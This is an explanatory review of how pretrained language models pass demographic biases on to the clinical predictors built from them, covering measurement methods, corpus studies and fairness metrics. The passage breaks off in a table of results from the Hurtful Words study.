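# Inherited bias in pretrained language models used for clinical prediction: detection, choice of base model and mitigation

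## What a clinical predictor can inherit from its base model

A clinical predictor is a model that takes in a patient's record and outputs a label such as a diagnosis, a risk or a triage level. Simple ones have existed for decades, many of them point scores that a doctor can add up on paper. More recently, hospitals and researchers have begun to build predictors from language models, because much of the information about a patient is in free-text notes. They usually start from a checkpoint, which is a saved set of model weights, and train it further on their own records. This checkpoint is the predictor's base model, and someone else has usually trained it.

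The text used to pretrain a language model describes people differently depending on their sex, race, age and wealth. Some of these differences reflect medical facts and others reflect prejudice or unequal care, and the model learns both. If a clinical predictor built on that model misses more sick patients in one group than in another, the hospital's data and the base model may both be partly responsible. Separating their effects starts with identifying the stages at which a predictor learns.

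### One predictor from start to finish

NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, has built two models that predict whether a discharged patient will be readmitted within 30 days. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the first, NYUTron. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, Lang1.

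A language model is first pretrained on unlabelled text, from which it learns to predict words. NYUTron, which follows the design of Google's BERT, learned to predict a hidden word from the words around it, while Lang1, like most chat models, learned to predict the next word from those before it. General-purpose models start with Wikipedia, books and web pages. NYUTron, which has 109 million weights, is unusual because it was pretrained only on hospital notes, 7.25 million of them from 387,144 patients. Lang1 was pretrained on a mix of 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of clinical text and 627 billion tokens from the internet.

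Continued pretraining is an optional step that trains an existing checkpoint further on medical text, using the same word-guessing task. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) took SciBERT, a BERT model pretrained on scientific papers, and trained it further on the notes in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. The resulting model could have picked up associations from both the papers and what clinicians wrote about their patients.

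Many current checkpoints have also gone through instruction tuning, in which a developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers so that it does what a user asks. This makes a model easier to talk to, but it doesn't make it a clinical predictor. For example, general instruction tuning did not improve Lang1's clinical predictions.

A pretrained model learns the clinical prediction task during fine-tuning. The NYUTron team labelled 506,740 discharge notes by whether an admission note followed within 30 days, then trained the pretrained checkpoint to output that label. Before fine-tuning, Lang1's AUROC on the hospital tasks stayed near or below chance throughout pretraining. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless found that pretrained models beat randomly initialised ones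 by 4.71 points of AUROC on readmission, even when all the available labels were used for fine-tuning.

From January to April 2022, NYUTron made predictions from discharge notes as doctors signed them, without influencing care. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 were followed by readmission, and the model had flagged 2,692 of those (82.3%). Readmission followed about one in five of all the discharges it flagged.

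One of the three ways to attach a task to a checkpoint is to use the checkpoint as a frozen feature extractor, as Zhang and colleagues did. They ran each note through it, appended the patient's age and three severity scores to the resulting vectors, and trained only a small network on top. They froze the checkpoint so that they could examine its representations without altering them. The network can use whatever the vectors encode about a patient's sex or race.

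Full fine-tuning, as with NYUTron and Lang1, updates every weight, so it can overwrite associations learned in pretraining. But training on the task's labels discourages only the associations that reduce accuracy on that task. Associations that improve accuracy or don't affect it can remain.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers and leaves 16.8 million frozen. The Lang1 team used LoRA on a rival model of 70 billion parameters, which was too large for them to fine-tune in full.

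### The swap test

Suppose a team fine-tunes two checkpoints on the same labelled records by the same procedure, and measures the same group disparity in both finished predictors. Any systematic difference between the two disparities comes from the choice of checkpoint. That difference is the inherited bias:

inherited bias of A relative to B = gap(A, same data, same procedure) − gap(B, same data, same procedure)

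Suppose a predictor finds 80% of the true cases among men and 70% among women, a gap of 10 points, and replacing only the checkpoint reduces the gap to 6 points. If chance is excluded, 4 of the 10 points depend on the choice of checkpoint.

That proviso matters because, with 1,000 true cases in each group, sampling error alone puts a 95% margin of roughly 5 points on the difference between the two gaps, assuming the two predictors' errors are independent. With 10,000 cases in each group, the margin falls below 2 points. Both predictors score the same patients, so a paired analysis will usually give a smaller margin. The gap also changes slightly when a team repeats fine-tuning with another random seed, so each checkpoint needs several runs.

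The remaining six-point gap does not necessarily come from the hospital's data. Two checkpoints pretrained on much the same web text may share a bias, and swapping one for the other cannot reveal it. A randomly initialised model is a poor baseline because it would differ in accuracy as well as in bias. In the NYUTron experiments, such a model needed 100,000 labelled examples to reach the AUROC that NYUTron reached with 10,000. A gap can also shrink without any benefit to women. Rates of 80% for men and 74% for women are a gain for women, but rates of 76% and 70% give the same six-point gap because the model misses more men.

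Jiang and colleagues tested how swapping the base model affected accuracy, with five runs per model. At 1,000 labelled examples, NYUTron beat a checkpoint pretrained partly on clinical notes from the University of Florida. With the full dataset, that lead disappeared (79.87% against 80.14%), but checkpoints pretrained without clinical notes remained 2.37 to 3.23 points behind. Plentiful labels can therefore remove the difference in accuracy between some checkpoints but not others. The experiment did not test whether disparities follow the same pattern.

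The cleanest test of how swapping the base model affects fairness used retinal photographs rather than text. In *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) pretrained two models identically on 904,170 images each, one set from a London eye hospital (mean age 69) and the other from a Shanghai screening programme (mean age 47). When both models were frozen and used to detect diabetic eye disease, the Shanghai model's AUROC was 0.073 higher than the London model's for patients under 40 and 0.047 lower for those over 70. The differences showed no consistent pattern by sex or ethnicity, even though every patient in the Shanghai set was Chinese.

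### What the swap holds constant

The task data add their own biases. The survey *Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models* (2022) lists the pretraining data, the representations learned from them, the fine-tuning data, and the labels as separate sources of bias, any of which can produce a disparity downstream.

*Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (Keeling, 2023) retells a famous example of bias in the labels. An American programme for very sick patients used a model that predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Choosing a different checkpoint would not have fixed this, because any checkpoint would have learned from the same wrong target. A swap test scored against such labels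 could even favour the checkpoint that reproduced them most closely.

Under-representation works differently, as Keeling illustrates with blood sugar control and stroke, which are more strongly associated in women over 55 than in younger women. A model trained on data with few older women learns the weaker association and applies it to everyone. *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models* (2024) reported an accuracy disparity of 12.14% across racial groups for a clinical BERT model, against 1.91% between the sexes, and linked the racial disparity to imbalance in the data. That link is plausible, but results from one checkpoint don't show how much choosing another would have reduced the disparity.

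The sources also interact, which makes it harder to attribute bias to any one of them. Keeling imagines a BERT model fine-tuned to predict violence from psychiatric notes. Pretraining has already tied "violence" to words such as "resist" and "non-compliant", and there is evidence that clinicians use such words more often for Black patients. The predictor may then overpredict violence for Black patients because the checkpoint's associations help turn a bias in the hospital's notes into a biased score. In a swap test, whatever part of this overprediction changes with the checkpoint counts as inherited. That seems the right convention for a team choosing a base model, as long as nobody treats it as a full causal account.

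### Four ways to measure a disparity

In the formulas below, TP is the number of sick patients the predictor flags, FN the number of sick patients it misses, FP the number of healthy patients it flags, and TN the number of healthy patients it does not flag. N is the size of the group.

| Measure | Formula | What a failure means for patients |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive-rate gap | TP/(TP+FN) in one group minus TP/(TP+FN) in the other; ideally 0 | The predictor misses more sick patients in one group |
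| Demographic parity | (TP+FP)/N is equal in both groups | One group gets more alarms, tests or beds, whether or not it is sicker |
| Equalized odds | TP/(TP+FN) is equal in both groups, and so is FP/(FP+TN) | Missed cases or false alarms fall more heavily on one group |
| Calibration by group | Among patients with predicted risk s, a share s has the outcome, in each group | A "20% risk" means 20% for one group and 30% for another |

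These measures conflict when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are sick in one group and 100 of 1,000 in another, and the predictor catches 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy in both. Equalized odds holds, but demographic parity fails because the predictor flags 24% of the first group and 17% of the second. Its flags are also correct 67% of the time in the first group and 47% in the second. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which a model fits each group well. When prevalence differs, such a model will be calibrated for each group but will violate both demographic parity and equal error rates. Unequal error rates alone therefore do not prove that a model is bad.

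The best measure depends on what the predictor is for. Zhang and colleagues prioritize the true-positive-rate gap, arguing that a missed diagnosis usually does more harm than a false alarm. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 63 measures in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026). They would report true-positive and false-positive rates side by side, and they advise against equalized odds as a single figure because it doesn't separate the two kinds of error. They think demographic parity can be useful where the labels themselves reflect unequal care. They consider calibration across groups desirable in principle and would plot it separately for each group.

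Comparing groups on only one measure can hide a disparity in the opposite direction on another. Zhang and colleagues compared patients on Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for older people, with other insured patients across 57 prediction tasks. The true-positive rate differed significantly in 33 tasks, and was higher for Medicare patients in 85% of those. The true-negative rate differed significantly in 48, and was higher for Medicare patients in only 6% of those. One would expect this if the classifiers flagged Medicare patients more readily, catching more of their illnesses but also raising more false alarms.

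### When a difference between groups is justified

A predictor that ignored age would estimate the risk of death poorly. Some uses of sex and ancestry are just as defensible as using age. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) cites SCORE2, a European cardiovascular risk score that treats men and women separately. It also describes harm from leaving out ancestry. Danish clinics judge fetal growth against Scandinavian norms, so a healthy fetus of Southeast Asian descent can look too small and be monitored needlessly. A fetus that is large for that population can pass as normal, and the mother may not be tested for gestational diabetes even though her risk is raised.

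Their counterexample is an American calculator for the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. It gave African American and Hispanic women lower chances, probably because race stood in for income, education and insurance. These lower estimates steered them towards another caesarean. The developers removed race from the calculator in 2021.

The calculator may well have been accurate on average, so accuracy cannot distinguish these cases. It is more useful to ask whether the attribute stands for something in the body that the decision should respond to or for how society has treated the group, and whether acting on it helps the patient. For a checkpoint, one can also ask whether an association matches the facts outside the training text. After continued pretraining on the MIMIC-III notes, which mention hypertension more often for men, the model of Zhang and colleagues linked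 the condition to men. That link has no medical justification, because hypertension is about equally common in men and women.

A fair predictor must still respond to clinical findings. A model that ignored every detail added to a patient case would look perfectly fair if the test added only social and demographic details. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) checked for this by adding clinical findings as well. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised the urgency in every case when the added finding was an active seizure and in about 90% of cases when it was severe pain. Social and demographic details had less effect on the urgency.

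### The case for auditing checkpoints, and the case against

The argument for examining a checkpoint before building on it has four premises:

1. Checkpoints carry associations between demographic groups and disease, behaviour or treatment.
2. A team can measure those associations before it fine-tunes anything.
3. The associations survive fine-tuning and turn up as disparities in the finished predictor.
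4. Acting on them early, by choosing another checkpoint or altering this one, makes the predictor fairer.

Correcting bias in the base model is appealing partly because one checkpoint can be fine-tuned for many predictors (NYUTron was used for five tasks), while a correction made during fine-tuning covers only one task. For this reason, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) proposed reducing bias once upstream, then letting others fine-tune without further precautions. Checking for bias after fine-tuning also takes little compute compared with pretraining. A NYUTron fine-tuning run took six hours on 8 graphics processors, whereas pretraining took three weeks on 24.

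The least disputed claim is that base models encode demographic associations, and *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) adds recent evidence for it. The main question is whether these associations survive fine-tuning, as the bias transfer hypothesis holds, because a checkpoint could contain many measurable associations that fine-tuning makes irrelevant. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found strong correlations between biases before and after adaptation, at least 0.94 for gender in one task, but it tested general-domain models adapted only by prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. The claim that reducing bias in the base model also reduces it in the clinical predictor needs further evidence, because two quantities can correlate across models even if lowering one does not lower the other.

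Bias may instead come mainly from the task data. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), also a study outside medicine, attributed most of the variation in downstream bias to the fine-tuning dataset. If the same is true in hospitals, a team should focus on its own records and labels.

Some clinical results also support this, though less strongly than they appear to. *ClinicRealm* found that fine-tuning sometimes introduced or worsened disparities between patient groups. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* measured mean true-positive-rate disparities of 3.7 points by sex, 7.7 by age and 4.6 by race in fine-tuned models, compared with at most 1.6 in models that were only given a few examples in the prompt. These comparisons show that fine-tuning can add disparity, but varying the method of adaptation doesn't show how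 much the disparity would have changed with another checkpoint.

Comparisons across checkpoints are more direct evidence on the dispute, and one of them, also on eye images, supports the rival view. *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* found the same accuracy gaps by age and sex whichever pretrained model it used. This seems to conflict with the age effect that Zhou and colleagues found. Both results may hold if the checkpoint's share of the bias depends on how much the pretraining populations differ, since those in Zhou and colleagues' study were more than twenty years apart in mean age.

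## How pretraining puts demographic associations into the weights

Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights after each word the model predicts. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. If the correct word is "Black" and the model gave it probability p, training raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other word's logit in proportion to that word's own probability. Over many examples of the same context, these changes balance when each word's probability equals its frequency in that context. So if "Black" completes 60% of the training sentences that begin "Most patients with sarcoidosis are", a perfectly trained model will give it a probability of 60%.

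Most contexts are too rare for a model to learn a separate frequency for each. Because the model uses the same weights for all of them, training on a sentence about one disease also changes its predictions for similar diseases and similar patients. The model can therefore apply an association to sentences that never occurred in the training text.

Experiments on general text show that editing the pretraining text changes the associations a model learns. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated short stretches of the pretraining of two OLMo 2 models on edited documents. Where a document mentioned a stereotyped profession, they switched the pronouns to the less expected gender. Both models then showed less gender bias in identifying whom a pronoun referred to. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced an earlier family of open models, reports a similar effect from changing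 pronouns in the last 7% or 21% of pretraining.

Words occurring together are only part of the cause, so counting how often they do is a useful but incomplete guide to what a model will learn. Nadkarni and colleagues also removed documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", just before the point where a model would have learned it. The models learned fewer facts, but their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above what they would have scored by always guessing the most common answer. Only removing every document that mentioned either half stopped the learning completely.

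### Why text frequency differs from prevalence

How often a text links a group with a disease depends on who has the disease and on when writers think a patient's group worth mentioning. If π is a group's share of the patients and m is the chance that a writer names the group when describing one of them, then:

share of group g in the text = π(g) × m(g) ÷ the sum of π × m over all groups

Suppose 15% of patients with a disease are Black and 85% are white, and that writers mention race for 40% of the Black patients but only 5% of the white ones. Out of 1,000 patients, the text would describe 60 as Black and about 43 as white. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would put the Black share at nearly 60%, about four times the true figure.

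In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared how diseases are associated with demographic groups in text, in model outputs and in actual prevalence. They searched The Pile, an 825-gigabyte English corpus, for the names of 89 diseases and for words denoting six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They counted a disease and a group as a pair if both occurred within a window of up to 250 tokens. They then measured the logits that models gave to ten sentence templates, one of which stated that patients with a given disease are usually of a given group in America, and averaged over the templates to rank the groups for each disease. For 15 diseases, they could also rank the groups by prevalence, using a US government health survey.

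The rankings were compared using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of groups, −1 when they disagree on every pair and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the Pythia and Mamba models, which were trained only on The Pile, tau between the models' rankings and those based on real prevalence was near zero at every model size. The models' rankings usually correlated better with the counts in The Pile, especially for gender.

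Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that the models' logits align with the pretraining text regardless of model size, but their detailed results show weaker alignment. They describe agreement on the top-ranked racial group as generally poor, and the larger models matched the text's gender distribution less closely than the smaller ones did. The models ranked Hispanic people second from bottom for almost every disease, whereas in The Pile, Indigenous people held that position for 86 of the 89 diseases.

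The racial comparison with prevalence is also flawed because the survey figures are rates within each group, while the counts and the template concern numbers of patients. White Americans outnumber Native Americans by about 85 to 1, so most patients with a disease can be white even if the disease is far more common among Native Americans. A model that ranked "white" first for such a disease would be right about the number of patients but still score badly. The comparison between men and women largely avoids this problem because the two groups are similar in size, and its correlation with prevalence was also near zero.

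Further tuning did not correct the rankings. Among 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, supervised training on example answers and direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers) left the order of racial groups almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and continued pretraining on medical text changed the order more, but neither brought it closer to real prevalence. In English, all the tuned versions ranked women above men more often than the base model did and favoured the Black group less often. Rankings also varied with the language of the template. Qwen 1.5 models tended to rank Asian people first in Chinese and English, but Black people first in Spanish and French.

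### Race and gender words near disease names

Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, counted gender and racial words near mentions of 18 diseases in RedPajama, a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens built to imitate the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model. They found that 43% of disease mentions had a gender word within a 100-word window, but only 8% had a racial one. A model's associations between race and disease may therefore come from a small share of these mentions.

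| Group | Share of group words near diseases | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| White | 37.7% | 57.8% |
| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Male | 56.4% | 49.1% |
| Female | 43.6% | 50.9% |

For every disease except hepatitis B, Black people were over-represented even relative to their share of actual cases. Hansen and colleagues suggest that writers tend to treat white as the default and leave it unsaid, as in the worked example above. They also point out that "black" is a colour, so a search for the word can also count uses that don't refer to race. Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with phrases such as "white blood cells". They tried software that could distinguish the meanings, but it was too slow for a corpus of that size.

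This ambiguity may help explain why the two studies differ on which racial group is mentioned most. In The Pile, white people were mentioned most for 87 of 89 diseases, while in RedPajama, Black people were mentioned most overall. The studies also used different corpora and keyword lists. Both found more mentions of men than of women, and that result is probably more reliable.

These counts describe corpora and models several generations old, and developers rarely disclose what newer models trained on. *How does my language model understand clinical text?* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025), a later corpus study, examined medical language rather than demographic groups. Models understood clinical jargon better when it appeared more often in their pretraining text, but much of the jargon common in hospital notes is rare there. The corpora also contained a non-negligible number of documents supporting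 disputed medical claims, which models could repeat.

### Reflection, amplification and distortion

A model's association can relate to its training text in several ways. Suppose that near some disease, a corpus uses "Black" and "white" in a ratio of 60 to 40:

- **Reflection:** the model's probabilities have about the same ratio.
- **Amplification:** the model's association has the same direction but is stronger, for example 80 to 20.
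- **Distortion:** the model's association runs the other way, for example 40 to 60, or has no counterpart in the text at all.

All three terms compare a model with its training text, so none of them measures accuracy. A model can reflect a corpus that is wrong about prevalence, and a distortion could by chance bring the model closer to the truth. Papers also define these terms differently. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* counts associations that run opposite to the training text as amplification, but under the definitions here they are distortions.

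A model's output can exaggerate an association even when its probabilities match the training text. If the model gives "Black" a probability of 60% and the software always picks the most likely word, every generated patient will be Black. This may partly explain what Hansen and colleagues saw when they compared RedPajama with patient cases written by GPT-4. Black patients with hypertension were slightly over-represented in RedPajama and massively over-represented in the cases, which looks like amplification. The result for Hispanic patients with tuberculosis looks more like distortion, because they were under-represented in RedPajama but over-represented in the cases. Neither interpretation is certain, since OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data and RedPajama is only a stand-in for it.

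Outside medicine, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that amplification is the usual pattern and that cleaner training data will not be enough to prevent it. Model-written text adds to the problem as it enters new corpora. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained general-domain models on synthetic text and found that bias can grow before the models show strong signs of deteriorating. Continued pretraining on synthetic clinical notes could carry the same risk, although nobody has shown this for clinical text.

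### Nine models, three corpora

Training the same model on different corpora can show what each corpus contributes. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) trained nine models from scratch, one for each combination of three architectures (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) and three corpora. Two of the corpora, SlimPajama and FineWeb, are general-domain. The third, HC4, is a healthcare corpus that the team assembled almost entirely from scientific articles and abstracts. They trained each model for one pass over 89 billion tokens.

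The main test concerned painkillers. The team took medical exam questions about patients in pain, cut each one off after the sentence that mentioned pain, and added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". For the ethnicity test, they used 72 such cases. GPT-4o rewrote each case to name one of seven ethnic groups, and a control version named none. The team then compared the probabilities that each model gave to nine opioids as the next words:

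R(drug, group) = median over cases of P(drug | group named) ÷ P(drug | no group named)

If R is above 1 and the difference is statistically significant, the drug counts as over-prescribed for that group. If R is below 1 and the difference is significant, the drug counts as under-prescribed. With nine drugs and seven groups there are 63 comparisons, so the team required a p-value below 0.05/63, or about 0.0008. The Net Bias Prescription Score is then:

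NBPS = number of over-prescribed drugs − number of under-prescribed drugs

For opioids it runs from −9 to +9. These are the scores for three of the seven groups:

| Group named | Architecture | HC4 | SlimPajama | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | GPT-2 | +3 | 0 | −5 |
| Asian | Llama 3 | +4 | −5 | −5 |
| Asian | Mistral | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | GPT-2 | −3 | −1 | −9 |
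| American Indian or Alaska Native | Llama 3 | +9 | +6 | +8 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | Mistral | +6 | −5 | −3 |
| White | GPT-2 | +4 | −7 | −7 |
| White | Llama 3 | +3 | −3 | +6 |
| White | Mistral | +1 | −1 | −1 |

For Asian patients, the direction of the bias depended largely on the corpus. No HC4 model had a negative score, and no model trained on general text had a positive one. For American Indian or Alaska Native patients, the architecture mattered more. The score was positive for Llama 3 and negative for GPT-2 on every corpus, and only Mistral's changed direction with the corpus. A checkpoint's training text is therefore not enough to predict the direction of its bias. Maslenkova and colleagues do not explain why architecture has this effect. With only one model for each combination of architecture and corpus, some of the differences could also be chance variation between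 training runs.

The score compares each group with patients of no stated group. GPT-2 trained on SlimPajama scores −7 for both white and Black patients, so mentioning either group made opioids less likely, but the scores show no disparity between the two. The score also counts drugs without measuring the size of the effect, so a small but consistent change in probability counts as much as a doubling. The test has no correct prescription to compare with, so "over-prescribed" does not mean that a patient would get too much medicine. For example, all three HC4 models had negative opioid scores for elderly patients, while none of the SlimPajama models did, and some of that difference might reflect justified caution.

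The models are also very small, with 124 to 179 million parameters, and Maslenkova and colleagues expect some of these sensitivities to shrink in larger ones. Their medical knowledge is poor. In one sample, a Llama model trained on SlimPajama continued a case of chest pain with a prescription for a heart-lung transplant. The results are weak evidence of how a large current model would treat pain. They may be more relevant to predictors that hospitals build on small checkpoints such as NYUTron's, but the researchers did not fine-tune the models for any clinical task.

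### Curated text is not neutral text

HC4's makers carefully selected articles by language, licence and subject, and removed duplicates. None of these filters concerns how an article describes a group of patients, and HC4 produced the most pronounced over-prescription by ethnicity of the three corpora.

The HC4 models nevertheless did well on a general test of bias, in which each model completed the openings of Wikipedia sentences about people and a classifier rated the sentiment of the completions. Compared with the original sentences, the HC4 models' completions showed no significant shift in sentiment by gender and were generally more neutral for ethnic groups. But scientific prose is neutral in tone, so a sentiment test may well miss an association between an ethnic group and a drug.

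The associations in the HC4 models also did not simply reflect unequal care. Maslenkova and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients receive inadequate pain relief and that white patients get more opioid prescriptions, yet all three HC4 models had positive opioid scores for Black patients. One possible explanation is that medical articles tend to name a patient group when they discuss a problem such as opioid misuse or undertreatment, so the words would appear together regardless of what doctors prescribe.

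Curation can fail in general text too. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that a corpus meant to resemble the language children hear had a higher share of toxic and hateful sentences than the corpus used for BERT.

### When staff describe patients differently

Hospital notes add a further problem because their wording reflects staff members' judgements. Keeling calls bias in the meanings a model has learned "semantic bias", and error rates alone may not reveal it. For example, GPT-3 completed "two Muslims walked into a" with violent language in 66 of 100 attempts. Semantic bias matters most obviously in chatbots, but Keeling's hypothetical predictor of violence shows how it could also affect a risk score.

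Suppose a hospital has records for 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients, and 100 in each group later become violent. Staff describe 80 of those 100 as "resistant" in both groups. Among the 900 in each group who never become violent, they use the word for 180 Black patients but only 90 white ones. So 80 of the 260 Black patients described as "resistant" become violent (31%), compared with 80 of the 170 white patients (47%). A predictor that used only this word would assign all of these patients the combined rate of 37%, which is too high for the Black patients and too low for the white ones.

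These records already meet the usual standard for representative data: the groups are equal in size, the labels are correct and nothing is missing. Doubling the number of Black patients would lower the combined rate only to 35%, still too high for them, and would make the error for white patients worse. (Keeling's own text describes the resulting calibration failure the wrong way round. If a model overpredicts violence for Black patients, fewer of them than of other patients at the same score will be violent.)

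A checkpoint already links words with related meanings, so the effect can spread from "resistant" to words that are rare in the hospital's labelled notes, such as "combative". These links also help pretrained models when labels are scarce, so removing them could reduce accuracy.

The argument remains a thought experiment. It depends on Keeling's assumption that staff use harsher words for the same behaviour. A difference in wording between groups is not enough to establish this, because the behaviour or circumstances may also have differed.

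### What later tuning adds

Many teams start from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, which may have acquired some of its associations after pretraining. Most evidence on this comes from outside medicine. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those people make. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data.

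Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked models to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, and checked whether each model's favourite answer stayed the same when they asked in other settings. OLMo 3 had a stable favourite on 9.8% of the 4,442 questions after pretraining and on 12.6% after all later tuning. The share of questions with an unstable favourite rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Pretraining thus accounted for most of the stable favourites, and later tuning for most of the unstable ones.

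Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found the opposite for geopolitics. They asked seven models, both before and after tuning, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral towards China after pretraining but favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 after tuning. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the pretrained models may have had preferences that their questions failed to elicit.

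These findings can all be true if the source of a bias depends on its topic. Medical associations with race and sex could come from pretraining, because they are widespread in ordinary text, or from instruction tuning, because they are a sensitive topic that developers try to control. A result for a pretrained checkpoint may therefore not hold for its instruction-tuned version, so a team needs to measure the exact checkpoint it plans to fine-tune.

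## Measuring associations inside a checkpoint

A team can test a checkpoint before labelling any records. The easiest tests measure the probabilities that the model gives to words such as "he" and "she". Others examine the vectors that the model computes before it produces those probabilities. These tests take more work, but they can show where the network encodes information about a patient's group.

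### The log-probability bias score

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, devised a score that later clinical studies borrowed. They designed it for BERT, which predicts hidden words. To measure how strongly a checkpoint links diabetes with men rather than women, one would:

1. Write a template such as "___ has diabetes" and read off the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank.
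2. Hide the disease too ("___ has ___") and read off the same probabilities again. These show how likely each word usually is in a sentence of that shape.
3. For each word, divide the first probability by the second and take the natural logarithm.
4. Subtract the result for "she" from the result for "he".

Suppose that revealing the disease raises "he" from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers "she" from 0.4 to 0.3:

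score = ln(0.6/0.5) − ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.18 + 0.29 ≈ 0.47

A positive score means the disease makes "he" more likely relative to "she". Raising e to the power of the score gives the factor by which the odds change. Here e^0.47 is 1.6, so the odds of "he" against "she" rise 1.6-fold, from 1.25 to 2.

The division in step 3 matters because models tend to give "he" a higher probability than "she" in most sentences, as *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) notes. Suppose that for a second disease the model gives "he" a probability of 0.48 and "she" 0.42. "He" is still more likely, but the score is −0.09 because the disease has made "she" more likely than usual.

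The same paper adds the two probabilities together to check whether a template is natural. In the diabetes example they sum to 0.9, so the model gives a pronoun a high probability there. If they summed to 0.001, the score would compare two words that are both very unlikely in that position. As the paper's title indicates, measured gender bias also fluctuates during pretraining, so two checkpoints from the same run can score differently.

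Kurita and colleagues compared their score with an older test based on the similarity between word vectors. They used five associations from research on human bias, such as men with careers and women with family. The older test detected none of them in BERT at the 1% significance level, while the new score detected all five. The two results are not fully comparable, because the new score replaced names that made the templates ungrammatical with common words such as "he" and "she".

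### Adapting the score to next-word models

A next-word model predicts each word only from the text before it, so the group word has to come after the disease. The model also has no mask token to hide the disease when measuring a baseline. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022), a study of general-domain models, substitutes a neutral word to get its baseline. A clinical test could compare the probabilities of "male" and "female" after "The patient with sarcoidosis is" with their probabilities after "The patient with an illness is".

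Leaving out the baseline can make the results very hard to interpret. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *CLIMB*, gave models the prompt "[diagnosis] is related to the name:" and measured the probability of popular names from eight groups, one for each combination of sex and four ethnicities. They averaged the probabilities within each group and then computed:

AssocMAD = average over groups of |group's probability − mean probability| ÷ mean probability

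If there were only two groups, with probabilities of 0.006 and 0.004, AssocMAD would be 0.2. Averaged over diagnoses that can affect either sex, AssocMAD ranged from 0.20 for two of the models to 0.97 for Llama 2 Chat 13B.

But a model that gave names the same probabilities after every diagnosis could still get a high AssocMAD, because some names are more common than others. The results for sex-specific diagnoses suggest that the models did favour certain names regardless of the disease. Llama 2 Chat 7B favoured male names for 99% of male-only diagnoses, but also for nearly all female-only ones. The 13B version favoured female names for 94% of female-only diagnoses, but also for most male-only ones.

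It is hard to tell from these scores whether medical training helped. OpenBioLLM scored 0.55, against 0.36 for the Llama 3 model it came from. Meditron, which came from Llama 2, scored 0.20, against 0.77 for Llama 2 Chat 7B. Some of Meditron's advantage may come from more even probabilities for names in general, and some may come from the chat tuning of the model *CLIMB* compared it with.

### *Hurtful Words*

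Zhang and colleagues applied the log-probability score to clinical text in 2020. They began with an example from SciBERT, the model they later trained on hospital notes. Given a sentence about a patient who "became belligerent and violent", SciBERT predicted that a "white" patient would be sent to hospital and a "black" patient to prison.

For a systematic test, they wrote templates on eight topics in the shorthand of real notes, such as "[gender] has a pmh of hiv" ("pmh" is past medical history). They scored SciBERT before and after continued pretraining on the MIMIC-III notes. In the table, a positive score means the model favours words for men in templates on that topic, and an asterisk marks a significant difference between the sexes (p < 0.01).

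| Topic | Templates | Men among patients with the label | SciBERT | After training on hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | 2,048 | 57.4% | −0.11 | +0.54* |
| Heart disease | 18,000 | 58.7% | −0.13* | +0.62* |
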